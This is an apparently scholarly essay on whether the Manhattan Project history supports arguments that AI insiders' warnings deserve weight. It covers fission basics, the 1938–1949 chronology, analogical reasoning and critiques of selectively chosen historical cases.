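# The atomic bomb as a precedent for AI: what insiders foresaw, what the public believed, and how much future harm should count

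## From nuclear fission to the atomic bomb, 1938 to 1949

An atomic bomb gets its energy from splitting the nuclei of heavy atoms. The United States built the first ones during the Second World War, in a secret programme called the Manhattan Project, and dropped two of them on Japanese cities in August 1945. Four years later the Soviet Union tested its own. Many people who warn about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) point to this history, because a small number of physicists thought the weapon possible, and told governments so, well before most other people had any reason to think about it. How good the comparison is depends a lot on what the physicists knew and when, what the bomb cost to build, and who else knew about it.

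### Fission and the chain reaction

Every atom has a nucleus of protons and neutrons. The number of protons determines which element it is (uranium has 92). The number of neutrons can vary among atoms of the same element, and physicists call the variants isotopes. More than 99% of natural uranium is uranium-238, with 146 neutrons. About 0.7% is uranium-235, with 143.

Fission happens when a neutron hits a nucleus and splits it. A uranium nucleus breaks into two roughly equal pieces that together weigh slightly less than the original, and the missing mass becomes energy, in line with Einstein's E = mc². A single fission releases far too little energy to matter, but it also releases neutrons, usually two according to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), written for the US Department of Energy. Those neutrons can split more nuclei, which release more neutrons, in a chain reaction.

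If every fission causes exactly two more, the number of fissions doubles each round. One fission leads to about a thousand after ten rounds and about a million after twenty. By the eightieth round the total is about 2.4 × 10²⁴, nearly the number of atoms in a kilogram of uranium-235. Splitting every atom in that kilogram releases as much energy as about 20,000 tons of TNT, according to *Statement Of The Problem*, a chapter of the official account that the physicist Henry Smyth wrote for the US government in 1945. Almost all of the energy comes in the last few rounds, so a bomb that blows itself apart ten rounds early releases about a thousandth as much, equal to about 20 tons of TNT.

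In a real chain reaction, many neutrons never split a nucleus. Some escape from the uranium, and others are absorbed by impurities or by uranium nuclei that don't split. Let *k* be the average number of neutrons from each fission that cause another one, so that after *n* rounds one fission has become *kⁿ*. With *k* = 1.1, a thousand fissions grow to about 117,000 in fifty rounds, while with *k* = 0.9 they fall to about five.

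One way to raise *k* is to use more uranium. Fission produces neutrons throughout the volume, but they escape only through the surface. Doubling a sphere's radius multiplies its surface by four and its volume by eight, so a smaller share of the neutrons escapes from a larger sphere. The critical mass is the amount of uranium at which *k* equals one, meaning that fission produces neutrons as fast as the uranium loses them. A chain reaction dies away if there is less uranium than this and grows if there is more. The simplest bomb design fires one piece of uranium down a gun barrel into another, combining two pieces that are each below the critical mass into one that exceeds it.

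### Why uranium-235 was the obstacle

Uranium-238 cannot serve as the explosive in such a bomb because it absorbs neutrons and cannot sustain a chain reaction. The builders therefore needed uranium that was mostly uranium-235, which makes up only about one part in 140 of natural uranium. Isotopes of the same element are chemically identical, so the two could not be separated in the usual way, with a chemical that reacts with one and leaves the other alone. The only difference to exploit was three neutrons in a nucleus of 238 particles. As of 1940, the only isotopes anyone had separated on a large scale were those of hydrogen, one of which weighs twice as much as the other.

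In principle, a laboratory could separate uranium-235 with a mass spectrometer, which sends charged atoms through a magnetic field that bends the path of the lighter ones more sharply. According to Gosling, a single 1940 instrument would have taken 27,000 years to collect one gram. The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of uranium, enriched to 80% uranium-235.

Uranium-235 has only three fewer neutrons than uranium-238, so separating them meant repeating the process many times in enormous factories, mostly at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. One plant scaled up the method of separating them with magnets. Another pumped uranium gas through a series of barriers, each with millions of microscopic holes per square inch. The lighter molecules got through slightly more readily, so the gas became very slightly more enriched at each barrier. Separation cost the US government something like a billion dollars,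 about 60% of the Manhattan Project's budget according to Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, a study of what the project might teach people developing later technologies.

Plutonium offered an alternative to uranium-235. When uranium-238 absorbs a neutron, it turns into plutonium in two steps. Plutonium also sustains a chain reaction, and chemists can separate it from uranium because it is a different element. Making it takes a nuclear reactor, in which a controlled chain reaction runs steadily. Plutonium was cheaper to produce than uranium-235, but a plutonium bomb was much harder to design. Plutonium from a reactor starts its chain reaction too early for the gun method, so the designers at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory in New Mexico, had to learn to crush a ball of it with a very even inward explosion. The United States pursued both routes at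 once because it did not know which would work.

### 1938 to 1945

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933, but he knew of no element that would support one. In December 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons in Berlin and found barium, an element a little over half uranium's weight. Lise Meitner, a refugee from the Nazis, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split. The American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Fission, 1938-1942* calls the discovery "totally unanticipated". The Italian physicist Enrico Fermi had split uranium in 1934 but thought he had made new, heavier elements.

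By 22 April 1939 a team in Paris had published measurements showing that fission releases enough neutrons for a chain reaction. A week later the *New York Times* carried an article on the possibility of huge fission explosions. Ord notes that a secret meeting on fission took place in Germany the same day.

In August 1939 Einstein signed a letter, which Szilard had helped to write, warning President Franklin Roosevelt that "extremely powerful bombs" might be possible and that Germany might be working on them. It reached Roosevelt in October. He set up a committee, which made its first outlay, of $6,000, in February 1940.

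The push for a full programme came from Britain. Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who were both working there, calculated in early 1940 that a bomb of nearly pure uranium-235 might need only a pound or two of it. Their reasoning relied on fast neutrons, the kind that fission produces. With slowed-down neutrons, the uranium would heat up and fly apart before much of it had split, a problem that by Ord's account the American programme missed for two years. The British government set up a committee, codenamed MAUD, which reported in July 1941 that ten kilograms would make a bomb, that existing aircraft could carry it, and that it could be ready in about two years. Lyman Briggs, who ran the American committee, filed his copy without showing it to his scientists. The Australian physicist Mark Oliphant eventually flew to the United States to find out why nobody had answered.

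Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, took the British findings to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941. A National Academy of Sciences report broadly confirmed them in November. Roosevelt approved the report on 19 January 1942, six weeks after Pearl Harbor, in a handwritten note suggesting that Bush keep it in his own safe.

Gosling thinks no single decision fully committed the United States to building the bomb. The Army set up the Manhattan Engineer District in August 1942, and General Leslie Groves took command in September. On 1 December, Groves told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building the plutonium works, one day before Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction. On 28 December, Roosevelt approved full-scale plants at an expected cost of $500 million. From then on, the project was a crash programme, meaning a state-funded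 effort to build a technology as fast as possible. Ord puts spending at about $15 million in the three years before September 1942 and more than a hundred times that in the three years after.

On 16 July 1945 the project exploded a plutonium device in the Trinity test in the New Mexico desert. Gosling gives its force as 18.6 kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT), while *The Manhattan Project* (Fehner and Gosling, 2012), a shorter history from the same department, gives 21. The refugee physicists had feared a German bomb, but Germany had surrendered in May without coming close to building one. After some argument among scientists and officials about whether to give a warning or a demonstration first, an American aircraft dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August. Another dropped a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki on 9 August, and Japan surrendered on 14 August.

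Nobody knows exactly how many people the two bombs killed. Wellerstein (2020), in *How many people died at Hiroshima and Nagasaki?*, finds that published figures cluster around two totals:

| | Hiroshima | Nagasaki | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government and military estimates, 1940s | 70,000 | 40,000 | 110,000 |
| Re-estimate by Japanese and other scientists, 1977 | 140,000 | 70,000 | 210,000 |

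Most of the gap comes from uncertainty about how many people were in each city when it was bombed. The early American counts missed commuters and Korean forced labourers, among others, and the doctor who led the Manhattan Project's count told Congress that he could offer little better than a guess. The later scientists also did careful work, though they felt that undercounting the dead was an injustice. Wellerstein warns against averaging the low and high estimates, since nothing suggests that the midpoint is closer to the truth. Counting later deaths raises the figures further. Gosling gives 200,000 for Hiroshima after five years and an eventual 140,000 for Nagasaki. For comparison, a single raid on Tokyo in March 1945 killed nearly 100,000 people, but it took a fleet of bombers dropping ordinary incendiaries rather than one atomic bomb.

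### The failed plan for control, and the Soviet bomb

In March 1946 an American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed a world authority over nuclear energy. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's summary, the authority would manage everything related to weapons and leave only peaceful uses to individual countries. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, a veteran adviser to presidents, presented a tougher version to the United Nations, which added penalties for violators that no country could veto.

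The two sides disagreed mainly about what should happen first. The United States offered to give up its bombs in stages, each one after the matching international controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bomb banned first, arguing that it could not negotiate fairly with a country that held a monopoly, and it would not give up its veto. Neither side changed its position, and the Soviet Union abstained when the plan came to a vote on 31 December 1946. The plan had failed within weeks of the vote.

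Baruch's plan might have failed even with a different order of steps. Fehner and Gosling say that the Soviet Union wanted its own weapons, and Ord notes that it expanded its programme straight after Hiroshima, months before Baruch presented the plan. Hiroshima had shown every government considering a bomb that one would work, which had been the most expensive thing to find out. Soviet agents supplied much of the other information the programme needed, including detailed drawings and data on the plutonium bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos. Historians often estimate that this spying saved the Soviet programme a year or two. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949.

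### How big the project was, and who knew

The Manhattan Project cost roughly $2 billion. Ord counts $1.83 billion up to the end of August 1945, and Gosling about $2.2 billion by the end of the war. Spending peaked in 1944 at about 0.4% of US gross domestic product, and employment peaked that June at a little over 125,000 people, or 0.2% of the workforce. The total was very large for a single weapon, but it equaled only about nine days of American war spending. Scientific work accounted for only 8% of the cost. Most of the money went on building factories, and most of the workers built or ran them.

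Very few of the workers knew what the factories were for. Many learned from radio reports of the bombing of Hiroshima. Congress knew little more. In 1944 it voted $800 million for the bomb under the heading "expediting production", and only seven or eight members understood what they were paying for, as the reporter Catie Edmondson explains in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. Albert Engel, a Michigan congressman who liked to turn up at military sites to look for waste, repeatedly asked to see Oak Ridge and was refused. Patterson (1945), the under secretary of war, records telling Engel that it had been indiscreet even to dictate his letter of complaint to a stenographer. Senator Harry Truman also asked questions, but the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, talked him out of pursuing them. Truman was not fully briefed until 25 April 1945, after he had become president.

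The Soviet government was better informed. A spy in London passed it a summary of the MAUD findings in September 1941, and by early 1942 it knew that the Americans were working on a bomb too, about three years before Truman did.

In 1939 and 1940 scientists talked publicly about the energy in uranium, and "U-235" became a byword for great things to come, according to *Statement Of The Problem*. Then Bush stopped American scientists from publishing on the subject, and public discussion stopped. We can therefore learn little from this period about whether ordinary people would have believed a warning about the bomb, because hardly anyone could give them one after 1940. Smyth opens *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the full official account, by saying that citizens can decide policy wisely only if they are informed. The government released it on 12 August 1945, three days after Nagasaki.

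In AI, the nearest counterparts to the project's scientists are the researchers at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Several of these companies say openly that they are working towards superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The counterparts to Groves and Bush are harder to identify. The people who decide how fast to go are mostly company executives who answer to investors, while government officials watch from outside, and the existence of the work is not secret.

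## The argument from the atomic scientists to AI, step by step

People who compare AI researchers with the atomic physicists usually do so in a sentence or two and leave the reader to fill in the steps. Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. People close to a technology can know that it is coming before others do.
2. They can foresee the harm it will do.
3. Their warnings are good evidence, and the public gives them too little weight.
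4. A near-certain harm deserves weight now, even though it lies in the future.
5. AI resembles nuclear weapons in the respects on which premises 1 to 4 depend.

The conclusion is that society should accept present costs to avert the harms that AI insiders foresee.

Insiders are people who work on a technology and have skills or information about it that outsiders lack. Premises 1 and 2 credit them with different kinds of foresight. A physicist can calculate whether a bomb will explode but may be bad at predicting whether governments will respond with an arms race. Premise 3 claims both that insiders' warnings are good evidence and that the public doesn't take them seriously enough, and the first could be true without the second. Premise 4 is a moral claim about only those harms that forecasters think are almost certain unless policy changes. The costs in the conclusion include benefits people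 go without and present problems they leave unsolved.

The argument also omits a necessary premise, that the measures society takes would reduce the harm. In 1939 Einstein and Szilard warned Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and the United States eventually built one. Someone could accept all five stated premises and still reject the conclusion because they think no measure society could reasonably take would prevent the harm.

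### Who argues this way

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has used the physicists' story in print at least twice, first in a reply to the technologist Jaron Lanier. In Edge's *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier had called worrying about an AI takeover "a massive misdirection". He thought the real danger lay in machines that can do physical harm, such as small killer drones, whether teenagers or software controlled them. In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" one day before Szilard thought of the chain reaction. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had talked of centuries, but Russell argued that the gap between an expert calling something impossible and somebody working out how to do it can be hours.

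Russell wrote that the story did not prove AI would be the end of the world, and that nobody needed a proof, "just a convincing argument pointing to a more-than-infinitesimal possibility". He made that argument separately, and it concerned goals. Suppose an AI is choosing values for *n* variables, and the goal its designers wrote down depends on only *k* of them. The AI will often push the remaining variables to extremes, which is bad if people care about any of them. Russell thought regulating basic research was infeasible and misdirected. He wanted the field to change its aim from pure intelligence to intelligence that provably shares human values.

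Two years later, Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe came closer to the full argument in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They were answering the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, whose survey had asked AI researchers when superintelligence would arrive. 67.5% chose "more than 25 years", which Etzioni called "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and he inferred that few experts saw a threat. Dafoe and Russell objected that he had never asked about a threat. They cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom's survey of the hundred most cited AI researchers, in which more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or catastrophically for humanity. Citing this survey is an appeal to insiders, as in premise 3. On timing, they argued that by Etzioni's logic, we should also ignore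 climate change, which is close to premise 4. The article again uses Rutherford to support premise 1.

The best-known text of this kind is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence published in May 2023. It calls for the world to treat the danger that AI could wipe out humanity as seriously as "pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories include Russell, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement compares AI with nuclear war in importance but does not claim that the two work alike. It gives no probability, date or mechanism, so a sceptical reader has little to go on except the names, and the statement depends almost entirely on premise 3.

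None of these texts calls the harm near-certain. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, come much closer to doing so in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to UnHerd's *What the tech giants aren't telling us* (2025), they want a global ban on frontier AI research, as enforceable as the treaties against nuclear proliferation. Premise 4 as written fits their view. Someone who puts the chance at 15% needs a different premise, that a large enough harm deserves weight even when it probably won't happen. People who accept one of these premises may well reject the other.

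### What an analogy can establish

An analogical argument uses accepted similarities between two systems to support a further one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), such conclusions are not certain but generally have varying degrees of support. *Analogy Bank for AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives this example: cigarettes might do more harm than good, and governments regulate them; AI might also do more harm than good, so governments should regulate it too. This works only if AI and cigarettes are "sufficiently similar in the relevant ways". Any two things are similar in some way, so without a test of relevance we could infer almost anything about anything.

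The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed such a test in a book on models and analogies in science, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes as an important early work. Her standard example compares the molecules of a gas to billiard balls. Both move and collide, and Hesse called these known similarities the positive analogy. The known differences, such as billiard balls having colours and molecules not, are the negative analogy. The neutral analogy is the set of properties that we don't yet know to be shared or not, and new predictions come from these. Hesse set two conditions on those predictions. The known similarities must have some causal connection to the property we want to infer, and the known differences must not include anything essential to that connection.

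The positive analogy between the bomb and AI includes specialists who warned governments about something that did not exist yet. The negative analogy includes who is in charge, since the Army ran the Manhattan Project in secret, while companies build AI fairly openly. The neutral analogy includes whether AI will cause a catastrophe and whether its insiders will turn out to be right.

Hesse's causal condition matters most here. Besides being clever and worried, the physicists had measurements that helped them foresee the bomb. By 1939 they could measure how many neutrons fission releases, and from such measurements they could begin to calculate whether a chain reaction would grow. AI researchers may be just as clever and worried, but that supports premise 1 only if something in their field serves the same purpose as those measurements.

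Premise 5 therefore combines several claims, because each of the other premises depends on different similarities between AI and the bomb. Premise 1 requires comparable forecasting methods. Premise 3 requires, among other things, a comparable public, but because of American secrecy the public of the early 1940s heard hardly any warnings that it could have disbelieved. Premise 2 requires comparable harms. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers of racing to build superintelligence: a rival may get there first, the race may start a war, and humans may lose control of what they build. It treats the first two as familiar from past arms races and the third as new. The history of the bomb could thus be a good guide to the chance of war over AI but be almost no help in estimating the chance of an AI takeover.

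### Existence proofs, base rates and policy templates

People use historical cases to show that something can happen (an existence proof), to estimate how often it happens across a class of cases (a base rate), or to find a policy that worked once and that governments might copy (a policy template).

Premises 1 and 2 require only that insiders *can* foresee things, so one example is enough to prove each. Szilard, Frisch and Peierls saw the atomic bomb coming, which proves premise 1. Premise 2 would need only one physicist who correctly expected the arms race, for good reasons.

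Premise 3 needs a base rate. To treat a warning as good evidence, we have to know how much more often insiders give such warnings when the danger is real than when it isn't, and we can learn very little about that from one case. Suppose we want to estimate something simpler, how often insiders' warnings come true, and we start by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. If we pick one warning at random and find that it came true, our average estimate rises from 50% to about 67%, but the 95% credible interval still runs from about 16% to 99%.

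The Rutherford story makes premise 3 look even weaker. Rutherford was as much an insider as Szilard and had a far bigger reputation, yet he dismissed atomic power the day before Szilard thought of the chain reaction.

Premise 4 doesn't depend on history, because if a near-certain future harm deserves weight now, it would deserve weight even if nobody had split the atom. Premise 5 requires a point-by-point comparison of the atomic bomb and AI.

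The history of the atomic bomb doesn't require any particular AI policy until someone says which trade-offs to accept. People have used it to argue for an inspectorate, a ban and a race. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* argued that the world had successfully cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and that AI needed the same level of effort. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate in May 2023 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, was a precedent for regulating AI. By contrast, Rendall and colleagues recount that in 2024 a commission set up by Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire human-level AI first.

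In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, thinks that nuclear history offers lessons but no blueprints. It took more than a decade after the war to build the first international nuclear authority, and states chose the instruments they could agree on over the most foolproof ones. President Eisenhower, who proposed the IAEA in 1953, also wanted to draw public attention away from the military uses of atomic energy. Röhrlich is just as wary of simple arguments against comparing nuclear technology with AI. Most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where the line between peaceful and dangerous uses was, although critics often say that this line is clear for nuclear technology and doesn't exist for AI.

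### What researchers do with the comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) is the fullest survey of the academic literature. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language work that draws lessons for governing AI from nuclear history, then followed up reference lists, and ended with 43 works. She excluded work that discussed the analogy without engaging properly with a nuclear case or theory, work that made no recommendations about AI, and work that only proposed extending existing law to cover uses such as AI weapons. Requiring recommendations probably affects the result, because a paper concluding that nuclear history offers no lessons for AI would have had trouble qualifying. The review is therefore better evidence of how people use the analogy than of how many scholars find it useful.

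Hatz sorts the works into four problem areas:

| Problem area | What researchers study | One lesson they draw for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early development and governance | Fission research from 1938, the Baruch plan | Rivals will reject a plan that locks in one country's lead |
| International security | Deterrence, Cold War competition | A race between closely matched competitors is especially dangerous |
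| International institutions and agreements | The IAEA, arms control treaties | Software is hard to inspect, so control the chips |
| Domestic safety regulation | Nuclear power regulators, liability law | Developers should have to show that risks stay below set limits |

Hatz argues that much nuclear-inspired research on AI does not depend on close similarity between the two technologies. This is a reply to critics, who often say that the technologies are too different because AI is software, it changes quickly, and private companies build most of it. Some of the research borrows concepts, such as a proposal that adapts mutual assured destruction into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which rival states hold back from seeking dominance through superintelligence because each could attack the other's AI infrastructure.

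Other researchers look for mistakes to avoid. Ord studied how Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project and argues that an AI project shouldn't put off its safety work until just before it succeeds, because its secrets would leak and rivals would be close behind. Differences between nuclear weapons and AI can help with this kind of work, since it is useful to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. The remaining function Hatz identifies is to widen the range of policies that people are willing to discuss. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan, for example, makes it harder to laugh at equally ambitious plans for AI.

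This seems a fair defence of the analogy as a source of policy ideas, but it gives little support to premises 1 to 3. Borrowing a concept from deterrence theory provides no evidence about whether AI is dangerous, or whether the people who say so are usually right. The uses Hatz defends mostly help readers who already think advanced AI needs governing.

### Objections to arguing from one famous case

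Nuclear weapons are a single technology, which one country built first in the middle of a world war. Several scholars in Hatz's review worry about this. Some call it a sample of one, and Ord points out that history doesn't directly show what would have happened otherwise. It helps somewhat that the Manhattan Project contains many forecasts we can check. For example, the MAUD committee expected a bomb in about two years, and it took four. But the forecasters read the same papers and talked to one another, so twenty of their forecasts are much weaker evidence than forecasts about twenty different technologies.

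A sharper objection is that people pick the case to fit the conclusion. In the Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander criticizes the argument that AI will be safe because people once worried about coffee and it turned out to be safe. He says this is no better than arguing that AI is a fish because someone was once wrong to think halibut isn't one. He then notices that Russell's story about Rutherford, which he had liked, seems to have the same form: people were wrong to call one thing impossible, so they may be wrong about superintelligence.

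Alexander tries several ways to rescue such arguments. As existence proofs, they refute only people who claim complete certainty, and hardly anyone does. They might instead serve as reminders of a general pattern, such as that panics usually come to nothing or that experts who say "impossible" are often wrong. But each side has plenty of examples (people worried too little about tobacco and leaded petrol), so a reminder is useful only if one pattern is more common than the other. Alexander doubts that anybody has shown this, though he admits that demanding such evidence would rule out more than 90% of discourse.

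The last way to save the argument is to treat the case as one small piece of evidence among many. How much it should change our view then depends on how the speaker found it. If someone searched for facts that favour Russia in its war with Ukraine and reported that "Russia has good tanks", we learn almost nothing, because we already expected at least one such fact to exist, whereas we learn a little if they came across it by chance.

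This is less of a problem for Russell's use of the story than for most. He was answering people who thought superintelligence was too remote to worry about, and he argued for the danger separately. The problem is bigger for the five-premise argument, which uses the bomb as evidence that insiders' warnings are generally reliable.

Barnett (2024), in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, makes the complaint about selection more broadly. One of his examples is Hinton's remark that AI takeover is like nuclear war, in that everybody loses. Barnett accepts analogies that explain an idea or show that something is logically possible, but objects to using them to show that it is likely. The researcher Ajeya Cotra, for example, had compared training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee that might attack its keeper as an adult. Barnett asks why she didn't choose a golden retriever, and suspects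 that a friendly dog would have undermined her point. He would rather people made detailed arguments about AI itself, or collected every relevant case and worked out a base rate.

In the comments, one reader objected that Barnett's own alternative, a "straightforward extrapolation" of current trends, also relies on unstated comparisons. Another suggested always setting an analogy beside a plausible rival and explaining why it fits better. That rule seems reasonable for the bomb. Anyone who compares AI with nuclear weapons should be able to say why electricity, another technology with uses almost everywhere, is a worse comparison. Even collecting every case doesn't settle the matter, since people can disagree about whether AI belongs with new weapons, new technologies in general, or predictions of the end of the world.

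People also remember famous warnings that came true and forget many that didn't. Suppose history contains 200 serious warnings by insiders, each with an independent 50% chance of coming true. Somebody searching for one that came true would be virtually certain to find it. If each had only a 2% chance, the searcher would still succeed about 98% of the time. Finding the example of the bomb is therefore almost no help in deciding which rate is closer to the truth.

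Memory can also err in the other direction, because a warning may look foolish after people heed it and fix the problem. Programmers spent years repairing the date bug that threatened computers in the year 2000, very little broke, and some people now cite the episode as a false alarm. Nobody can tell from anecdotes which of these biases is stronger, so premise 3 has to rest on a systematic record of warnings that includes the failures.

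People who warn about AI sometimes object to such a record, arguing that AI is unlike anything before it and that past false alarms are therefore irrelevant. That may be true, but the physicists' example would then be irrelevant too.

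## Did physicists know that the bomb was coming?

From about 1903, physicists knew that atoms contain an enormous amount of energy, but until 1939 none of them knew how to release it in useful quantities. Some were sure that somebody would find a way and others that nobody would, but neither side had the evidence to settle the matter. So premise 1, that people close to a technology can know it is coming before others do, gets most of its support from what happened after 1939.

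### Atomic energy before fission

Radium gives off heat and radiation year after year without any fuel. Frederick Soddy, a chemist who worked with Rutherford in Montreal, concluded that atoms must hold a great deal of energy. In 1903 he described the earth as "a storehouse stuffed with explosives" that might need only a detonator. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) traces four decades of this kind of speculation and credits Soddy with being the first to warn the public. His work inspired H. G. Wells to write *The World Set Free* (1914), a novel in which atomic bombs destroy the world's great cities.

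Soddy and Wells correctly foresaw the bomb but were wrong about how it would work. Both imagined speeding up radioactive decay, so that energy normally released over billions of years would come out at once. Rutherford pointed out in 1914 that every attempt to change the rate of decay had failed, and he didn't think Wells's idea looked promising. His assessment was fair, and the bombs of 1945 used a different process, fission.

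Nobody could usefully predict when the bomb would come, either. Eminent scientists disagreed so widely that newspaper readers in the 1920s could find one to support whatever they already believed. The Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky wrote in 1922 that people would certainly control atomic energy, perhaps soon and perhaps in a century. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane expected it too, but only after people had travelled to the Moon. Robert Millikan, who ran the California Institute of Technology, thought the creator had made the world too foolproof for humans to do it titanic damage.

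### Rutherford and Szilard in 1933

Rutherford made his "moonshine" remark on 11 September 1933, at a meeting of the British Association in Leicester. Reports differ on how much he ruled out. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the account in the journal *Nature*, says he called hopes of power from splitting atoms "the merest moonshine", and the cable from London in the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) is just as blunt. Badash and colleagues quote a more careful version, which covers only "the means at present at our disposal". According to a 1939 biography, he added that he thought we were unlikely ever to obtain such power. He was right about the means available in 1933, but badly wrong about the future if the biography is accurate.

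He had good reason for his doubts. Physicists at the time split atoms by firing charged particles at them, and almost all the particles missed. Splitting a lithium nucleus with a proton releases about 17 million electron volts (a unit of energy used at the atomic scale), but only about one proton in a hundred million split a nucleus. If accelerating each proton took a million electron volts, the experimenters were putting in about six million times as much energy as they got out.

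Neutrons offered a way round this problem because they have no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron in Rutherford's laboratory the year before. The *Nature* account predicts that the neutron would be a powerful tool for research, a few lines above the "moonshine" remark. By 1936 Rutherford was telling audiences that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities, if somebody could find a way to make a lot of them using little energy.

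A chain reaction would be such a way, because it makes its own neutrons. Decades later, Szilard recalled reading about Rutherford's speech in a newspaper, walking through London, and realising as he crossed a street that an element which absorbed one neutron and released two could keep a reaction going. The usual date for this is 12 September, the day after the speech, and the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* gives it without qualification. But the story comes from Szilard himself, who by then could not say whether the speech had been in August, September or October. Hargittai, in *Leo Szilard*, says only that it happened one day in September. The earliest firm date is the spring of 1934, when Szilard applied for a patent. The gap between Rutherford's remark and Szilard's idea may have been one day, but it could have been weeks.

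Szilard's idea was also far from a design for a bomb. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Katja Grace asked the historian why other physicists had shown so little interest, and he answered that the patent assumed a nuclear process that nobody knew to exist. Szilard imagined something like artificial radioactivity, in which a neutron makes an ordinary atom radioactive, and also speculated about particles made of two or four neutrons. His first candidate was beryllium, which seemed unstable enough only because the published mass of helium was wrong. Wellerstein calls him "half-crank and half-visionary" and sees no good reason for anyone in 1934 to have thought the idea would work.

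Szilard himself nearly gave up on the chain reaction. In the last days of 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which held his patent, asking to withdraw it because indium, another promising element, had turned out to be useless. That same month, Hahn and Strassmann had found barium in their uranium. About four weeks after his letter, Szilard cabled the Admiralty to ignore it.

Russell's moral is that an expert's "impossible" can be overturned within hours. This is half right, since eminent experts can be wrong about what is impossible. But nobody worked out how to release atomic energy in September 1933. Szilard realized only that it could be done if some element had the right property, and other people found that element more than five years later while looking for something else.

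An essay in UnHerd argues that an educated layperson in the early 1930s, with Soddy on one side and Rutherford on the other, should have been uncertain and therefore a bit scared. That seems right, and it assumes much less about what experts knew than premise 1 does, because a layperson can reasonably worry about a bomb without any expert knowing that one is coming.

### Missing fission, 1934 to 1938

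The next few years are the weakest part of the record for the claim that insiders see things coming. Fermi mistook split uranium for heavier elements, and so did leading radiochemists in Berlin and Paris. Over the four years after his 1934 experiments, they tried to identify as many as sixteen sources of radioactivity in uranium bombarded with neutrons, and took ten of them for new elements. As Ord notes, Fermi even received the 1938 Nobel Prize for elements he had not made. The German chemist Ida Noddack suggested in 1934 that the nucleus might be breaking into large pieces, but she offered no proof and her paper had little influence.

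Experience misled physicists, because every nuclear reaction they had seen threw out something small, at most an alpha particle (two protons and two neutrons). Badash and colleagues think no scientist was prepared to believe that a nucleus could lose a much larger piece. In 1936 Niels Bohr, the leading atomic theorist of the time, told the Danish academy of sciences that practical atomic energy seemed more remote the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions. Einstein compared trying to obtain it to shooting at birds in the dark, in a country with few birds. Bohr struck his forehead and said what fools they had all been when Frisch later explained fission to him.

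Knowing more physics probably made these people more sceptical, because they understood exactly why the known methods would fail. However well they understood those failures, they could not have deduced from them that an unknown method existed.

### What changed in 1939

Once the news of fission was out, the chain reaction was easy to think of. In the previous six years, only Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had considered one. In early 1939, by Ord's account, Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and Robert Oppenheimer in California all thought of it independently within about a week. Oppenheimer first tried to prove that fission was impossible. After seeing the evidence on an oscilloscope, he suggested within minutes that neutrons should come out as well, and he was soon talking about bombs. John Dunning wrote "Here is real atomic energy!" in his notebook at Columbia University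 in New York on the night of 25 January.

Other physicists were slower to see the possibility. When a colleague suggested a chain reaction to Frisch, who had named fission, Frisch concluded that fission couldn't release enough neutrons for one, because otherwise uranium deposits would already have exploded.

The newspapers followed within days. The *Evening Star* in Washington put fission on its front page on 28 January but told readers that it had no practical significance as a source of power. *Science News Letter* seems to have been the first publication to connect fission with explosives. Its article of 11 February advised readers to discount talk of blowing up the world. At a physics meeting in Washington at the end of April, Bohr said that a chain reaction in pure uranium-235 could in theory destroy everything for miles around a laboratory. Wendell Furry of Harvard agreed that such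 an explosion could leave a hole in the landscape but thought it very unlikely that anyone would cause one. A week or so later, the *New York Times* reporter William Laurence wrote that a tiny amount of uranium-235 would blow a hole 100 miles across, which is far larger than any bomb has ever made.

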